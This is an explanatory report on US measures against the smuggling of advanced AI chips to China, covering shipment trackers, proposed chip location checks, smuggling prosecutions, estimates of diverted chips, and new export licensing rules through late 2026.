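On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had already secretly put location trackers in selected chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The Citizen's reprint, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, has a Singapore and New York dateline but names no reporters, so Freifeld's involvement is unconfirmed.

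Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the tactic were the main sources. Five others in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contained chips from Nvidia and AMD. Two of those five described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips. It had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

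The sources said that BIS is typically involved and that Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. Those two agencies declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. A later version of the story, Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), added a statement from Nvidia: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." This is consistent with the report, which said the authorities placed the trackers.

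Reuters could not determine how often investigators had used trackers in chip cases or when they had started. The five supply-chain sources did not know who had installed the devices or where along the route. It was unclear whether trackers had helped the United States trace the smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that Reuters had reported in January.

Two of the supply-chain sources were resellers in China who dealt in export-controlled chips. They had first-hand reason to worry about trackers but could not know how common they were. A US court document from the same month offers some support. In an affidavit against two Chinese nationals accused of illegally shipping AI chips, an investigator described a message warning one of them that servers containing Nvidia's H200 might have a tracker on them. The message shows that people accused of smuggling expected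 trackers, though not that the authorities had planted one in that shipment.

The tactic is decades old. Reuters found a court decision about a 1985 case in which US customs officers, acting on a search warrant, intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval, one source said, but a judge's warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal trial.

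Agents use trackers in individual investigations to follow suspicious shipments, and the buyer is not supposed to know. Location verification would cover every controlled chip sold under the new rules, and buyers would know about it in advance. A tracker can follow a crate on its way to a data centre, while a chip can answer signals only after it gets there.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on signal delay, using servers it runs, and that Blackwell chips will reportedly get them first. They cite a Reuters report on the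 technology by Nellis and Martina, not Freifeld.

Customers choose whether to use the software, so it is useful to a data-centre owner who wants to prove that its chips have not moved, but a smuggler would leave it off. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the location technology as under development and mentioned no enforcement case that had relied on it.

Nvidia remained cautious in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), their reaction when technical safeguards came up was "yeah, of course we can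 do this". Foster said that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. The H100 prototype is better evidence that the checks are feasible, although it does not show that they would work reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Objections to location checks

Cost looks like the weakest objection. IAPS thought a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million to develop the chip software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the extra government spending at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. By comparison, Nvidia had $17 billion in revenue from China alone in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

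It is harder to judge how much enforcement the money would buy. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". They expect location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think the shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. Feldgoise explained their modelling to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks in any of them. That is a good reason to prefer signal checks as the main method, but the simulations don't show how much smuggling either method would deter, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

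Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. IAPS replies that its method would not allow invasive monitoring, because it only lets an owner prove a chip's approximate position. The check needs little access to the rest of the chip, but any software that answers outside messages can contain mistakes, and a flaw in a compulsory feature would affect every customer at once.

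Foreign buyers may not care how narrow the feature is if they distrust the government behind it. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Supporters expect the reverse, and the original House text, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Representative Huizenga's office, predicts that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. A buyer in Malaysia might well accept location checks in exchange for easier access to chips. But the prediction does not oblige BIS to approve any extra exports, so the buyer would be accepting the checks before knowing what it would get in return.

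China raised a sharper version of this concern in July 2025, when its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the risk that its chips contained "backdoors" for remote access or control. Nvidia strongly denied this. Location checks don't require a remote shut-off, since a chip can answer a timing signal without accepting any command to stop working. But the American proposals give the suspicion some basis. Foster wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, and IAPS discusses disabling chips whose location a regulator cannot verify. Ruling out a shut-off in the law would help Congress convince foreign buyers that it is asking only for location. Beijing would probably still object. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply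 chains*.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might run cloud services for an American company or, from the same location, train models for an intermediary with ties to China. Avellar and Grunewald treat this as a separate problem and propose closer checks on who owns the buyer and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. Both remedies depend on company records, and a false customer can try to deceive the companies that keep them, just as a false end user can deceive a server maker.

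## From smuggling charges to licences for whole countries, November 2025 to December 2026

Between November 2025 and March 2026, US prosecutors brought three criminal cases involving false customers of this kind. In the first, prosecutors allege that two Chinese nationals and two US citizens used a fake property business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of Nvidia chips through Malaysia to China without licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). The indictment became public on 19 November 2025. The chips were worth millions of dollars, much less than those in the later cases. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of all chip smuggling to China by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number at about 400, all of them Nvidia's older A100s. Senator Elizabeth Warren still cited the case as an allegation in a June 2026 letter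 to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

### The $160 million case

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced a larger case, in Texas. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and many of the chips in the Texas case were H200s.

The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a shell company to order more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the server maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies paid through intermediaries in several Asian countries. Hsu told Lenovo that the first batch, worth $10.8 million, was for a user in the United States, but a courier flew it from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. For the next order, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, but BIS agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

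The group then turned to warehouses around New York. Investigators say workers there covered Nvidia's labels with a meaningless brand name, "SANDKYAN", and that the group declared the chips as "adapters" and exported them to Canada. In May, acting on information they had received, BIS agents quietly removed another consignment from a New Jersey warehouse. The owners apparently thought thieves had taken it. They sent a team to inspect the goods and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account.

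Hsu pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling and Benlin Yuan of organising the inspection team. Both pleaded not guilty and in early 2026 faced a jury trial in Houston. Lenovo said Hsu had falsified identity and compliance papers, and The Wire China found no sign in the court documents that the company took part.

The $160 million includes chips that the group tried to export but never got out of the country. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the number Hsu ordered.

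### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported the charges for Reuters, and the closing credit also lists Freifeld for additional reporting. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* summarises the indictment in more detail. The alleged route had four steps:

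1. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", ordered servers and posed as their end user.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of which it had assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers went from Taiwan to Company-1 elsewhere in the region.
4. Workers repacked them in unmarked boxes, and brokers sent them to buyers in China.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. False leases could hide inadequate facilities, which BIS had listed among its warning signs in May 2025.

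The auditors also needed to see servers, so the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could put them on the dummies. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could mistake a dummy for the real server. The signal checks that Congress is considering would be harder to pass with a dummy, because it has no working chip to respond.

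Reuters reported that prosecutors had charged the three with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to the summary of the indictment, that figure is the value of servers sold to Company-1 from about 2024. Prosecutors gave a specific value for servers diverted to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, about $510 million. But in another passage, quoted by Epoch AI, they allege that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion went there, which seems a fair reading.

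Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The company said it had cooperated with them, put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw later resigned from the board. The chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the three had deceived the company too. Super Micro's independent directors began an investigation that also covers its export compliance programme.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, Freifeld reported from the court docket in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts were conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice, according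 to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). That summary of the Reuters story dates the start of the scheme to October 2023, while the copy with Freifeld's byline gives "around 2024".

Sun's plea is much stronger evidence of a smuggling scheme than the indictment alone, but it does not prove Liaw's involvement or the full $2.5 billion. Liaw still denied the charges after the plea, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The trial had been due in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, which survives as a repost on an internet forum, says the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro.

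### Estimates of all smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. That would be about a third of China's total computing power, though the 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For one, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or overstated claims, and then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is discovered. The resulting median for this estimate was 530,000.

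For the other estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass these sellers, it reached a median of 700,000.

The weakest number is the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that it can't tell from the evidence whether the true rate is nearer 10 or 80 per cent. The allegations are also concentrated in two companies, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which account for almost nine-tenths of the list. The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the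 inventory gap doesn't prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the three estimates were independent.

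In July 2025, the Financial Times used a more direct method, relying on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Singh in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*. The newspaper reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. Reuters could not verify the figure.

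The $1 billion can't be added to the sums in the Super Micro case, because both may include some of the same servers. The figures also use different prices. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. At that markup, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025 would have sold there for roughly $770 million to $1 billion. Either the two figures overlap heavily or the Financial Times found only part of the trade.

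### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Warren's letter also cites a Bloomberg interview on the same subject from 20 November, the day after the Florida indictment became public.

Nvidia's written statements were more careful. After the Super Micro charges, it called diversion "a losing proposition" because it does not service or support smuggled systems. It told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia was arguing that smuggling is impractical, without denying that it happens. Lennart Heim, the researcher who had earlier estimated TSMC's output for Sophgo, partly agreed. He thought schemes like the one in Texas could not supply the huge clusters needed for frontier AI, but might supply research institutes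 or military users that need fewer chips. The Super Micro case fits that argument less well, because Epoch AI estimates that it involved about 80,000 chips.

Warren asked the board's audit committee what records supported the "no evidence" claim. The letter also cited Culper Research, which alleged that China still accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Culper is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its figure needs independent support.

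At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang testified that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

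### The overseas subsidiary gap

Some Chinese companies may not have needed smugglers to get advanced chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance on selling these chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, such as a Chinese AI firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that the guidance closed a potential loophole the Commerce Department had created a year earlier.

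In 2023 BIS introduced a worldwide licence requirement based on where a buyer had its headquarters, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explained at the time. A Chinese company could not avoid it by taking delivery in another country. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 also required licences for these sales. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it did not say whether the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

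A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". The January 2026 licence policy for the H200 gives this some support, because it kept a presumption of denial for foreign buyers with Chinese parents, which makes sense only if those buyers needed licences. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed, saying the loophole had allowed Chinese subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence and that they had "very likely" done so at scale. Any such sales made without a licence broke the rules if BIS is right, but may have been lawful if McGuire is.

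The guidance told exporters that BIS would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. It did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. BIS had been much stricter about Huawei's chips a year earlier, when it warned that even using or repairing an Ascend could break US law. McGuire also pointed out that BIS had stopped requiring TSMC and other chip factories to make extra checks that their customers were not fronts for Chinese companies, and that the guidance did not restore those checks.

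Reuters updated the story as replies came in. An early version, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (Freifeld, 2026), credits Potkin with additional reporting and names Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell processors and AMD's MI350x. Commerce, Nvidia and AMD had not yet responded. The later version, with a joint byline, names only Blackwell in its opening and adds replies from BIS and Nvidia. It also reports that an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington before BIS acted. Both versions say it was unclear how many chips had gone to these subsidiaries, but give an estimate of hundreds of thousands from one unnamed source in the chip industry. NTD's copy, published under the same title as the early version, keeps the uncertainty but omits the estimate.

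Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because Commerce had already sent it a letter requiring a licence for such sales. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out large-scale purchases, because Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, and a letter to Nvidia would not necessarily bind them.

Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* suggests that the gap could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The gap might explain part of the rise, but the region was also building data centres quickly, as FDD acknowledges. FDD's Jack Burnham goes further than Reuters and treats the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips illicitly. He wants Commerce to start cutting off Chinese firms' access to any chips they obtained unlawfully, and Congress to investigate how many there were. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times read the "clarification"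 as an admission that a loophole had existed.

Chips sold through the gap would not count towards Epoch AI's total unless someone later moved them into China. Epoch AI also leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, a practice it described in April 2026 as generally permitted.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted that rental market with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also requires licences for whole countries where BIS sees a risk of smuggling. Megaspeed shows why BIS might want both measures. The company rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and has also been suspected of sending chips to China, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Huang resigned from Nvidia days before the rule came out, after scrutiny of ties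 to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within those countries. If Company-1 was in one of them, the sales in the Super Micro case would now need a BIS licence. The Texas scheme would have been harder to stop this way, because Lenovo thought it was making a domestic sale.

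The rental restriction applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, including their foreign subsidiaries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip at the upper limit of January's H200 policy scores just under 21,000, so about 570 such chips would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's work across several sites.

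An operator that buys chips for local customers may also need a licence if it later uses them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind as "contestable".

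Buyers in the five countries are exempt from the new licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report the sale. A smuggler could falsely claim a US parent, as Hsu falsely claimed a US user, but the report would at least give BIS a claim to check. The rule also exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The South Korean report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) specifies that this exemption covers commercial recommendation systems that meet certain conditions.

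The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it, crediting the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Reuters reported that Commerce was under pressure after reports that it had turned a blind eye to smuggling. The Straits Times published that story as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) without naming a reporter, so it is unclear whether Freifeld worked on it.

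The rule soon appeared to affect legitimate buyers too. On 26 November the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) carried Reuters' account, again without a byline. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt would end once the companies had worked out how to comply. Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro did not immediately comment. The reported halt did not include Brazil, the fifth country covered by the new licence requirement.
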